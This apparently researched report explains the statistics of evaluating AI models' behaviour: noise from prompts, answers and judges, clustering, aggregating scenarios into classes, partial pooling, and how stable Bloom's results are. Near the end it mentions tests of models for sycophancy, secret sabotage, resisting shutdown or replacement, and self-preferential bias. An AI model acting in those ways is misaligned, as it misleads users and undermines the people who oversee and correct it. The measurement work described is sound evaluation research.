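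Repeated answers help more when answer noise makes up more of the total, and in most of Wang's paired comparisons it was larger than the noise from sampling prompts. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from prompt sampling was typically less than half the standard error from answers. It was only about a sixth as large in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The paired difference between those runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, which is not significant, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run.

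There were exceptions. On CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about short programs, answer noise dominated at a sampling temperature of 0.8 but prompt-sampling noise dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. An argument in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. For a single model's score, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At a temperature of 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The answer variance disappears but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

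Lowering the temperature can also shift the average. If the model's chances of answering correctly are spread from 1/3 to 1 across questions, its accuracy rises from 67% to 75%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. When a model answers in a single word without reasoning first, the evaluator can instead use the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which eliminates answer noise without changing the model's behaviour.

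Another option is to use the same random numbers to choose each model's words, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. If this tends to make both models right or wrong together, part of the answer noise cancels in the difference between their scores, just as shared difficulty does. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, comparisons of Llama models needed up to 40% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The evaluator has to control the random choice of words, and the models have to share a vocabulary. The method can also change the ranking when people or judges compare three or more models in pairs.

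With enough repeats, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives an example in which one model has a 60% chance of getting each true-or-false question right and another has 61%. Enough samples will show that the second is better, but if each model answered by majority vote over many attempts, both would score 100%. The company has to decide separately how large a difference matters to its customers.

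### Why repeated runs hide prompt-sampling noise

Evaluators often run a whole test several times and use the spread of the results as the error bar. This spread reflects only V_answer, because every run contains the same prompts, and a selection that happens to favour one chatbot favours it in every run.

In the invented test, a standard error calculated from answer noise alone over ten runs would be √(0.20 / 10 / 500), or 0.6 points, so a difference of 1.2 points would appear significant, when the correct threshold is 2.1 points. With 100 runs, the apparent threshold falls to 0.4 points, but the correct one is still 1.8. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, for basing its confidence intervals on answer noise alone. The same problem affects training curves, which show a model's score on one test as training proceeds. Two curves can stay apart throughout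 because the test happens to suit one of the models.

Variation between runs is the right measure only if these exact prompts are all that matters, as in a driving test with published questions. Even then, the averages from five runs give a poor estimate of that variation. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the run averages had about 500 times the variance of one based on the answers to each question.

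To include both kinds of noise, the company can average the K score differences for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the variance of these averages across prompts. This variance is larger than V_prompt because it also includes V_answer / K. In the invented test with five answers per prompt, it would be 0.04 + 0.20 / 5 = 0.08, twice the true V_prompt. To decide whether to add prompts or repeats, the company has to subtract V_answer / K. When Wang left out this correction on MATH500 with five answers per question, the estimate was off by about 70%, and adding questions did not help.

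### Related prompts and small test sets

Miller's paper, a common starting point for error bars on AI evaluations, recommends reporting a standard error with every score, averaging repeated answers, comparing models prompt by prompt, and calculating in advance whether a test is large enough. It also recommends a correction for related groups of prompts, called clusters. The formula for the standard error assumes that prompts are drawn independently, but several questions about one passage, or several paraphrases of one scenario, partly repeat the same information.

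Suppose each cluster has m prompts and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of r. Clustering then multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (m − 1) × r

If the company writes 100 scenarios in five wordings each and r is 0.5, the factor is 3, so its 500 prompts give about as much information as 167 independent ones.

The effect of correcting for clustering varies between tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with the correction and 0.44 without it. The correction multiplied the standard error by 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. To apply the correction to a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts the mean difference from each prompt's difference and adds up the results within each cluster. The standard error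 is the square root of the sum of the squared cluster totals, divided by the number of prompts.

Another remedy is to draw many imitation test sets from the data and measure how much the result varies between them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions with all their paraphrases, which keeps the clusters intact. Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. Treating ten answers to each of 500 prompts as 5,000 independent prompts would wrongly lower the invented test's threshold from 2.1 points to 1.4.

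These formulas also rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this approximation works for thousands of prompts but usually makes error bars far too small with fewer than a few hundred. Wang accepts it above about 100 questions.

In the extreme case where a chatbot passes all 20 prompts, the scores don't vary, so the usual standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a chatbot with a true pass rate of 86% would pass all 20 about one time in 20. A Bayesian interval that initially treats every pass rate as equally likely runs from 84% to 99.9%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend similar Bayesian methods, along with non-Bayesian alternatives to intervals based on the bell curve.

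Small paired comparisons can mislead in the same way. Suppose that on 30 prompts, A passes five that B fails, and they get the same result on the other 25. A leads by 16.7 points with a standard error of about 7, which appears significant. The sign test uses only the five prompts on which they differ. If the chatbots were equally good, each of these prompts would be equally likely to favour either one, and all five would favour the same chatbot 6.25% of the time, so the lead is not significant at the 5% level.

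### What more prompts cannot average out

A correct standard error across prompts doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of judge or the wording of the judge's instructions. In Messing's simulation of such error bars, each test used one randomly chosen wording, judge and temperature. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 42% with 20 prompts to 7% with 2,000.

Adding prompts made the intervals narrower but didn't move them closer to the truth. With Messing's settings, the choice of wording, judge and temperature typically shifts the average by about 0.23 units however many prompts there are, while adding prompts shrinks the interval from about 0.15 units on either side of the average to 0.015. Using three wordings and allowing for their differences raised coverage to about 55%, also using three judges raised it to about 85%, and also using three temperatures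 brought it to the intended 95%. Messing set the three effects to similar sizes to make each one visible, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real test.

The simulation is about the score of one system. In a paired comparison of two chatbots, only judges and wordings that favour one chatbot over the other cause this problem.

The relative importance of judges, prompts and repeats depends on whether the result is a single verdict or an average. Messing's safety data consist of 141 responses from four models to 36 prompts in AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The first version of the study broke down the variance of single verdicts, and a later version did the same for the benchmark average.

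| Source of variance | Single verdicts | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between judges about particular items | 43.9% | 16.7% |
| Overall differences between judges | under 1% | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | about 18% | 20.8% |
| Different effects of wording on different judges | about 1% at most | 12.4% |
| Residual variation, including repeated calls | about 28% | under 1% |

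As on MT-Bench, averaging over many items reduces the effect of judges' disagreements about particular items, but not the effect of differences in their overall strictness. It also removes almost all the call-to-call noise, so repeating calls adds little.

### Dividing a budget between prompts, judges and repeats

A decision study uses such a breakdown of the variance to plan a test. The evaluator runs a small pilot, scoring every item with several wordings, judges and repeats, and estimates each variance component. The evaluator then uses a formula to predict the standard error of any larger design. Psychologists developed the method for human raters, whose limited time restricted what they could try, but a model evaluation can vary every factor by making more calls.

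For the company's comparison, we can add three components to the invented example. The judges' preferences for one chatbot over the other have a variance of 0.0003, the corresponding effect of wording has a variance of 0.0001, and disagreement between judges about the difference on particular prompts has a variance of 0.06. With M judges and W wordings, the variance of the measured difference is

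V_prompt / N + V_answer / (N × K) + 0.0003 / M + 0.0001 / W + 0.06 / (N × judges per prompt)

Each design in the table uses 1,500 judge calls per chatbot.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 prompts, three answers each, one judge, one wording | 2.7 points |
| 500 prompts, one answer each, scored by three judges, one wording | 2.7 points |
| 1,500 prompts, one answer each, one judge, one wording | 2.4 points |
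| 500 prompts, three answers each, with a different judge and wording for each answer | 2.0 points |
| 1,500 prompts, one answer each, rotating three judges and three wordings | 1.8 points |

With one judge and one wording, the standard error can't fall below 2.0 points even with unlimited prompts. Having three judges score the same answer helps little, because two thirds of the calls go to answers the company has already scored. Spreading the judges over different answers is better, as long as both chatbots get the same judge and wording on each prompt.

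*CyclicJudge* shuffles the scenarios and assigns judges to them in rotation, which requires no more judge calls than using a single judge. On MT-Bench, with five judge calls per scenario, a single judge and the full panel of five ranked different models first in 51% of samples. Rotation reduced this to 20%. Both figures measure disagreement with the panel, so they do not show that the rotated ranking was closer to human opinion.

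Messing used the safety data to project the cost and standard error of 360 designs. Compared with a baseline of one wording, one judge and no repeats, three wordings and three judges reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats reduced it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost. Using fewer items and more judges reduced the standard error by 9% without exceeding the baseline cost.

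The pilot doesn't have to be large. In Messing's ideology study, a $16 pilot with 30 items ranked the main sources of variance in the same order as the full $75 run. It predicted the full run's variance to within 5.8% for forced choices but underestimated it by 25.5% for ratings. Those 30 items were also part of the full run, so a separate pilot might predict less well.

### Why Wang and Messing disagree about repeats

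Wang recommends averaging many answers per prompt, while Messing finds that repeats mostly waste money. In Messing's test on MMLU with a fixed number of calls, repeating every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding questions first and then, when those ran out, adding wordings.

Much of the disagreement arises because Messing estimated average scores, while Wang estimated differences between models on the same questions. This distinction matters in Messing's own MMLU figures, where differences in question difficulty shared by all the models made up 49.6% of the variance in single answers. Another 20.6% came from questions that suited one model better than another, 7.6% from wording affecting some questions differently from others, and 19.8% from residual variation, mostly from repeated answers. For one model's average, unlimited repeats could therefore remove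 at most about a fifth of the variance that comes from questions and answers.

Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same questions removes the shared difficulty, and also the effect of wording if it is the same for both models. The other two components count twice, once for each model, which leaves about 41 parts of variance from questions that suit one model better and 40 from residual variation. Unlimited repeats could remove at most half of this variance, and some of the residual would remain because it comes from combinations of question, wording and model.

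The repeats in Wang's analysis are also new answers from the tested model, whereas those in Messing's safety study were new verdicts from the same judge on the same response, which could not show what else the model might have answered. The large judge effects in Messing's study have no counterpart in Wang's, because there an answer key or a program determines whether an answer is right.

Neither result settles how many repeats a comparison of two chatbots' sycophancy needs, because the comparison is paired, like Wang's, and also depends on judgement, like Messing's safety study. Answer noise also differs between models. On MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, *CyclicJudge* estimated it at zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but at 0.27 for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. The company could pilot 50 scenarios with five answers from each chatbot and have at least two judges score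 every answer. If V_answer is several times V_prompt, repeats are worth considering. If the judges disagree about which chatbot is better, the company should add judges before it pays for more answers.

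## When does grouping outputs into a broad class of behaviour give a more reliable score?

The company's sycophancy score averages results from scenarios about investments, essays and family quarrels. It measures a real difference between chatbots only if a chatbot that flatters users more than its rivals do in one scenario also tends to do so in the others. Psychologists have studied whether people behave consistently across situations since at least the 1920s. From the start, their results cast doubt on the idea that words such as "honest" or "shy" describe such consistent behaviour.

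### The argument about traits in people

Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) turned these doubts into an open dispute. Researchers kept finding a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between people's questionnaire scores for a trait and what they did, and Mischel coined the term "personality coefficient" for it. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance in the behaviour.

Mischel also separated three meanings of "trait". It can be a summary label for stable differences observed between people, a construct that researchers find useful for explaining those differences, or a real quality inside a person that causes them. Calling a chatbot sycophantic in the first sense only means that it flattered users more than other chatbots did. Saying that it flattered a user because it is sycophantic uses the third sense, and that claim needs evidence beyond the flattery itself.

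Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen proposed in 1974 that a general attitude should predict a multiple-act criterion, an index of many different acts, even if it predicts no single act well. In their study, attitudes to religion predicted an index of religious acts well but single religious acts poorly. A later review, *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, calls this the principle of aggregation. Under its counterpart, the principle of compatibility, a researcher who wants to predict one specific act should measure the attitude to that act.

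A field experiment found the same pattern in observed behaviour. *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure* measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a town, then offered them different ways to act on those attitudes over eight months. The attitude score had an average correlation of 0.29 with single acts, but correlated more strongly with an index that combined them.

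Arithmetic accounts for much of the improvement. If k acts each correlate at a with the attitude and at r with one another, then

correlation of the attitude with the total = k × a / √(k + k × (k − 1) × r)

With ten acts, an a of 0.29 and an r of 0.2, the correlation between the attitude and the total is 2.9 / √28, or 0.55. The attitude still predicts each single act just as poorly, but the chance influences on single acts partly cancel in the total.

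In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein extended the argument to repeated occasions. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* reports that, for several kinds of response, reliability rose as Epstein averaged over more occasions. Epstein later concluded that single items of behaviour are usually too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad disposition.

### Spearman-Brown applied to scenarios

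The Spearman-Brown formula, used earlier for several judgements of one output, also applies to scenarios. Scenarios replace judgements, and models replace outputs. The evaluator scores many models on the same scenarios and calculates the correlation between the models' scores for every pair of scenarios. If the mean of these correlations is r, the average score over k scenarios has a reliability of k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

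| Scenarios | Mean correlation 0.02 | Mean correlation 0.1 | Mean correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Even a mean correlation of 0.1 is enough for 50 scenarios to separate the models well. At 0.02, about half the variance in a 50-scenario score is noise, and reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes 196 scenarios, compared with 36 at 0.1.

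Observed scores on two scenarios can correlate weakly because the scores are noisy or because the models' expected scores are themselves weakly correlated, and the two causes need different remedies. Suppose the expected scores correlate at 0.2, but half the variance of each observed score comes from noise in the answers and the judge. The observed correlation is then 0.1, and repeating the answers and judgements can raise it only towards 0.2. If the expected scores correlate at only 0.02, repeats are nearly useless, and the company needs many more scenarios or a narrower class.

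Critics of aggregation replied to Epstein that a stable average still doesn't predict what a person will do next. The same formula shows how far this is true. The correlation between an average and the score on one new scenario is

√(reliability of the average × r)

With 50 scenarios and an r of 0.1, the average would correlate with a single new scenario at √(0.85 × 0.1), or 0.29, which is within Mischel's range. Even an unlimited number of scenarios would raise this correlation only to 0.32. The same 50-scenario average would correlate at 0.85 with the average of 50 new scenarios. Mischel and Epstein were therefore both right, because Mischel was describing predictions of behaviour in a single situation and Epstein was describing predictions of averages.

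A textbook chapter, *The Person-Situation Debate*, argues that people who call someone friendly or conscientious usually mean how that person acts over the long run, which is also what matters in choosing a roommate or an employee. Long-run behaviour matters in the same way to the company when it chooses a chatbot for thousands of customers, but the customer who is about to invest his savings in a restaurant can learn little from a low average about the answer he will get.

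A person's average behaviour may also be consistent from week to week because each week brings the same situations. Similarly, 50 scenarios about bad investments could produce a very reliable score, but it would only measure sycophancy in investment advice. The evaluator would need other kinds of scenario before calling it a score for sycophancy in general.

### A class that mixes two behaviours

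A class can have high reliability even when it contains more than one kind of behaviour. Suppose the company's test has 25 scenarios in which a user disputes a correct fact and 25 in which a user asks for feedback on weak writing. Suppose also that scores correlate at 0.2 between scenarios of the same kind and at 0 between scenarios of different kinds. A model's tendency to give way on facts then doesn't predict its tendency to overpraise.

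For each half, the formula gives a reliability of 25 × 0.2 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) = 5 / 5.8, or 0.86. If every scenario score has a variance of 1, each half has a variance of 145, of which 125 reflects real differences between models. The halves are unrelated, so their variances add up, and the total has a reliability of 250 / 290, again 0.86.

If the evaluator instead puts the average of all 1,225 pairwise correlations (0.098) into the Spearman-Brown formula, the result is 0.84. Nothing in either figure gives away that the test measures two unrelated things. But three chatbots with very different behaviour can get the same total:

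| Chatbot | Gives way on facts | Overpraises writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A homework service would probably prefer A, and a company that sells feedback on manuscripts would prefer B. The average accurately measures something neither company needs. Epstein, a prominent advocate of aggregation, warned that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and reduce both reliability and validity.

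Models can have opposite strengths within one benchmark. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) compared text-to-image models. Many of the prompts on which Imagen clearly beat Muse involved writing words in the picture, while a substantial share of those on which Muse was better involved counting objects. Imagen also tied with a third model, SDXL, on one category of prompts but was significantly worse on another. The researchers point out that no single ranking of the models holds for every prompt when performance depends on several skills.

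### Averaging, merging and coarse bins

Evaluators use "aggregation" for three operations that have different effects. The table assumes that the company starts with sycophancy scores from 1 to 10.

| Operation | Effect on noise | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over more outputs of the same kind | Reduces it | Which outputs were good or bad |
| Merging several behaviours into one class | Reduces it only because each average now covers more outputs | How the behaviours differ |
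| Replacing the ten-point scale with a few bins | Removes small variations within a bin but magnifies those near a cut-off | How far each score is from the cut-off |

Merging two classes of scenarios lowers the standard error because the average covers more scenarios. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2, an average over 25 writing scenarios has a standard error of 0.40. Adding 25 factual scenarios lowers this to 0.28, but the average no longer measures writing feedback alone. Adding 25 more writing scenarios instead would lower the standard error just as much without changing what the score measures.

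Coarse bins usually make a comparison less precise. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that one chatbot's curve lies slightly higher than the other's. The company can compare the averages of the full scores, or it can count how many outputs reach a cut-off. Counting uses only part of the information, so it needs more outputs for the same certainty:

| Share of outputs that reach the cut-off | Outputs needed, compared with full scores |
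|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 2.0 times as many |
| 10% | 2.9 times as many |
| 5% | 4.5 times as many |

Grouping scores into more bins loses less information. Three bins of equal size ("low", "medium" and "high") keep about 79% of the information in the full scores.

Coarse bins can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. In the earlier suite with a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.6, about 2.3% of judgements are 7 or more. Two independent judgements of the same transcript agree on pass or fail about 97% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.22, and only about a quarter of the transcripts that fail the first time fail again.

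Yes-or-no verdicts lose less information when a judge gives many of them for one output. In tests on images and on Arena conversations, Maia Polo and colleagues had some of their judges write a checklist for each prompt and mark each item as present or absent. The researchers then sorted the share of items present into ten ordered levels, which turned the crude checks into a graded score. A company that starts with a graded score and keeps only a pass or a fail loses that detail.

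Bins are still appropriate when the decision has a threshold. If any answer that helps with a crime is unacceptable, however mild the help, the company needs to know how often the system gives one, and an average score could hide this. The company can also keep the full scores and calculate the failure rate from them, since it can't recover the scores from the rate alone.

### Breadth and precision

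A fixed budget forces a choice between measuring one behaviour precisely and measuring several roughly. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who studied tests for selecting employees, described this as a trade-off between bandwidth and fidelity, terms they borrowed from communication theory. With 100 scenarios and a mean correlation of 0.2 between scenarios of the same kind, the company has these options:

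| Behaviours measured | Scenarios for each | Reliability of each score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.56 |

Going from one behaviour to two barely reduces reliability, because 50 scenarios per behaviour still give a very reliable score. Going from ten to twenty reduces it much more. The best row depends on how the company will use the results. If its decision to release a chatbot depends on one known fault, it needs a precise score for that fault. If it doesn't yet know where the faults are, ten rough scores are more useful than one precise score for the wrong behaviour.

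The company can also test in two stages, starting with ten scenarios for each of ten behaviours and then adding new scenarios for the two that look worst. It should judge those two mainly on the new scenarios, because behaviours picked for their bad first-stage scores tend to be less bad than those scores suggest (regression to the mean).

Judge models can also reduce the number of human labels needed for narrow scores. Maia Polo and colleagues used many scores from judge models to estimate which skills each prompt requires and how good each model is at them, then adjusted the results to fit a small set of human labels. With 10% of the available labels, they could tell some models apart within single categories. That was fewer than two human labels per prompt on the image benchmark, and fewer than one for every two prompts on BigGen Bench, a text benchmark.

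Estimates at this level of detail depend heavily on the statistical model. In one comparison on Arena data, the study estimated that Llama-3.3-70B was better than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 8% of prompts and tied with it on about 24%, and concluded that Llama could replace Gemini on about 32% of prompts with no loss in performance. However, it counted a tie whenever the interval for the difference included zero. Such an interval means only that the data don't establish which model is better, so the two may not be equally good. Most of the prompts had also never been used to compare these two models, so the estimates rely on data from other prompts and other models.

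### Partial pooling

The company can combine the noisy score for each behaviour with the average for the whole class by using a hierarchical model, which treats the behaviours as members of a class. The model moves each behaviour's score towards the class average, and it moves noisy scores further than precise ones. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage.

Let y be the chatbot's observed average for one behaviour and m its average for the class. The noise variance of y is s², and τ² is the variance of the behaviours' true averages around m. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

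pooled score = m + w × (y − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The formula has the same form as the correction for a single transcript's score, with w in place of reliability. If the behaviours hardly differ (τ² is small), w is close to 0 and each pooled score is close to the class average. If the noise is small, w is close to 1 and the observed score barely changes.

In an invented example, the chatbot's class average is 3, τ is 0.5 and single scores have a standard deviation of 2 within each behaviour. We treat these figures as known, although the company would have to estimate them from its data.

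| Behaviour | Scenarios | Observed average | w | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way on facts | 100 | 3.4 | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| Overpraises writing | 16 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 2.7 |
| Endorses bad investments | 4 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 3.6 |

For behaviours with four scenarios each, pooling reduces the typical error from 1.0 to 0.45 points if the assumptions hold. The reduction comes from assuming that a true average far from 3 is very unlikely.

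The assumption makes the score misleading when the chatbot really has an unusual fault. Suppose its true average on investments is 6.0, perhaps because its training included a lot of enthusiastic business writing. The pooled score of 3.6 makes the chatbot look only slightly worse than usual, and the 95% interval from 2.7 to 4.5 excludes the true average. More data would bring the pooled score closer to 6.0, to 4.5 with 16 scenarios and 5.6 with 100, but a company that trusts the first result has no reason to collect more.

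The observed averages can suggest that a behaviour does not fit the model. Under the model, an average over four scenarios should differ from the class average by about 1.1 points, the square root of 0.5² + 1². The investment score differs by 3 points, or 2.7 times as much, which should happen less than 1% of the time. The company should therefore publish observed scores beside pooled ones and test any behaviour that stands out with new scenarios. It can also replace the bell curve for the behaviours with a distribution that allows for occasional extreme values, so that the model shrinks large deviations less. Pooled scores are a poor basis for declaring the chatbot safe when a single serious fault would block its release.

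### How to check whether a class belongs together

The most direct evidence that two scenarios belong to the same class is that models that score high on one tend to score high on the other. But newer models may do better at everything, which would make even unrelated behaviours correlate. The company should therefore compare correlations within the proposed class with those between its scenarios and scenarios from other classes, such as deception. If they are about the same, a separate "sycophancy" score adds nothing to a general score for good behaviour.

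This check needs many models. Botas and colleagues tested 18, which gives the correlation between two scenarios a standard error of about 0.24, far too large to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.02. Averaging over many pairs of scenarios helps, but every pair uses the same 18 models, some of which may be closely related.

Maia Polo and colleagues use cohesion to measure how similar the prompts in a class are in the skills they require. Their method describes each prompt by ten numbers, one for each skill it may require. Cohesion is the share of the total that lies along a single direction, calculated as the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. It is 1 if every prompt in the class requires the same mix of skills. In an idealised version of the mixed class, where 25 prompts require only one skill and 25 require only another, cohesion is 25 / 50, or 0.5.

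The cohesion value depends on the scale of each skill, which the fitting procedure does not determine. Doubling all the prompts' numbers for one skill and halving the models' numbers for it leaves every predicted score the same, but raises the cohesion of the mixed class from 0.5 to 0.8. Evaluators should therefore fix the scale before they give much weight to a cohesion value.

A simpler check is the split-half method, in which the evaluator divides the scenarios into two halves, scores every model on each and correlates the two sets of scores. If each half of the mixed class contains both kinds of scenario in equal proportion, the halves correlate at 0.76, which looks like good evidence for a single class. But if one half contains the factual scenarios and the other the writing scenarios, the correlation is 0. A random split mainly tests whether there are enough scenarios, so the evaluator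 also needs to split them by any feature that might separate different behaviours within the class, such as topic, conversation length or author.

An evaluator can test whether the class score predicts anything new by calculating each model's score without one scenario and using it to predict the model's score on that scenario. The predictions should be better than guessing the same score for every model. The improvement will be modest even for a sound class, since a single scenario with an r of 0.1 correlates with the other 49 at only 0.29. The mixed class does just as well on this test, because each left-out scenario still has 24 of its own kind among the rest. To detect the mixture, the evaluator has to leave out a whole kind of scenario at a time. The factual scenarios would then fail to predict the writing scenarios at all.

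Maia Polo and colleagues ran a related test by hiding some of the human labels and predicting them. A simple model that gave each system one fixed level of ability predicted the hidden labels worse than their full method on all three benchmarks. The full method also used scores from judge models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of treating prompts differently.

If a class fails these checks, the company can still report an average, as long as it presents it as a mixture. If the company knows what share of customers' conversations involve disputed facts and what share involve weak essays, it can weight the average by those shares to estimate how much sycophancy customers will encounter overall. The estimate depends on those shares and can't predict how the chatbot will behave for customers who ask about something else.

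## How stable are measured differences in behaviour between current models?

Once the company has decided what its sycophancy score covers, it still has to know whether a difference between two chatbots will reappear if someone else runs the test, words it differently or builds the chatbots into other software. Several studies published since December 2025 have varied these conditions.

### How Bloom builds and scores a test

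Bloom, the Anthropic tool whose ten-point scale and cut-off of 7 the company's test copies, automates the whole evaluation. A researcher supplies a seed, which is a file that describes the behaviour and sets options such as the length of the conversations. Four stages follow:

1. In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and any example transcripts, then writes a detailed account of what to measure.
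2. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the tested model.
3. In the rollout stage, a model acts out each scenario. It plays the user, makes up the results of any tools and adapts to the tested model's replies.
4. In the judgment stage, a judge model scores each transcript, and a further model call summarises the whole suite.

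Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models on four behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the judge looks for | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional sycophancy | Validating a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs | Five-turn conversation |
| Instructed long-horizon sabotage | Secretly completing a harmful side task set by the instructions | 15 turns with simulated tools and no user |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown or replacement | Five turns with simulated tools and no user |
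| Self-preferential bias | Favouring an option linked to the model itself when it should judge neutrally | One turn |

Each model went through three suites of 100 transcripts per behaviour, or 19,200 transcripts in all. Claude Opus 4.1 ran every stage.

### Wide gaps and narrow ones

Some differences between models are too large for noise to explain. On delusional sycophancy, Anthropic reports an elicitation rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On self-preferential bias, however, most of the GPT models scored between 53% and 61%. With 300 independent transcripts per model, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 8-point gap between the highest and the lowest is barely significant, and the order of the models in between is unknown. A paired comparison isn't possible because Bloom normally generates new scenarios for each run.

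The error bars in the published charts show the standard deviation across the three suites. Three values give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the suites' rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to about six times the observed value.

To check that Bloom detects real differences, Gupta and colleagues made ten altered models by instructing Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 to behave oddly, for example by defending the interests of inanimate objects. They hid this instruction from the models that conducted and judged the test. With three suites of 50 transcripts for each version, Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered models from the originals. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but the original promoted itself about as often without that instruction.

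Many of these gaps were also wide. The elicitation rate for defending objects rose from nearly 0% to about 70%, and for deferring to users from about 0% to 44%. With 150 transcripts per version, a gap of about 11 points would have been statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues also used the same description of each behaviour to instruct the altered model and to generate the test, which makes detection easier. The result is good evidence that Bloom finds strong tendencies that someone has described in advance, but not that it can rank two ordinary models that differ by 5 points.

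The judge, Opus 4.1, also did well in its main check, where its scores on 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with human scores. With so few transcripts, the 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Gupta and colleagues also picked transcripts from across the whole scale, which tends to raise a correlation, and they had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Other judges had lower correlations on the same transcripts, at 0.75 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B.

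When several judge models scored each of 50 transcripts five times, the Claude models almost always gave a transcript the same score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially on transcripts with high averages. A company that replaced Opus 4.1 with GPT-5 as its judge would get noisier scores that matched human scores less well.

### Why scenarios with middling averages vary most

Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with a very high or very low average score gave similar scores each time, while scores for those in the middle varied widely. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. On a scale from 1 to 10, scores with a mean of m have a standard deviation of at most

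√((m − 1) × (10 − m))

The limit is 4.5 points for a mean of 5.5 but only 2.1 points for a mean of 1.5, because few scores can be high when the mean is so close to the bottom of the scale.

Scores in scenarios with middling averages vary because a small change in the conversation can lead the model to give either a high-scoring or a low-scoring answer. In an invented case, the user with the restaurant plan mentions in one run that his wife is worried, and the chatbot advises caution and scores 2. In another run he doesn't mention her, and the chatbot cheers him on and scores 9. The average is 5.5, as it would be for a steady run of 5s and 6s, but here it describes neither answer. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they made small changes to the scenarios instead of repeating them exactly.

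The company can use this to decide which scenarios to repeat. A scenario that has scored 1 twice probably doesn't need a third run, but one that has scored 2 and 9 does. Elicitation rates also vary less near 0% than near 50%. With 300 transcripts, the 95% interval is about 5.7 points on either side of a rate of 50%, but only 2.5 points on either side of a rate of 5%.

### The model that conducts the test

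The rollout model writes the user's side of the conversation, so it affects how strongly a scenario pushes the tested model towards the behaviour being measured. Gupta and colleagues ran the same scenarios with four rollout models, keeping Opus 4.1 as the judge. One altered model was instructed to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. Its average score was about 6 points higher than the original model's with three of the rollout models, but only 1 point higher with the fourth, GPT-5.

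Results also depend on which model writes the scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues asked models for questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. These question sets sample different populations of prompts, so rates measured on them are not comparable. Gupta and colleagues advise users to cite every Bloom result with its seed.

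Such shifts matter more if they change how the models rank. Gupta and colleagues compared rankings of four Claude models by self-preferential bias across different test settings. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when every setting produces the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied conversation length and 0.38 when they varied the reasoning effort of the model running the test.

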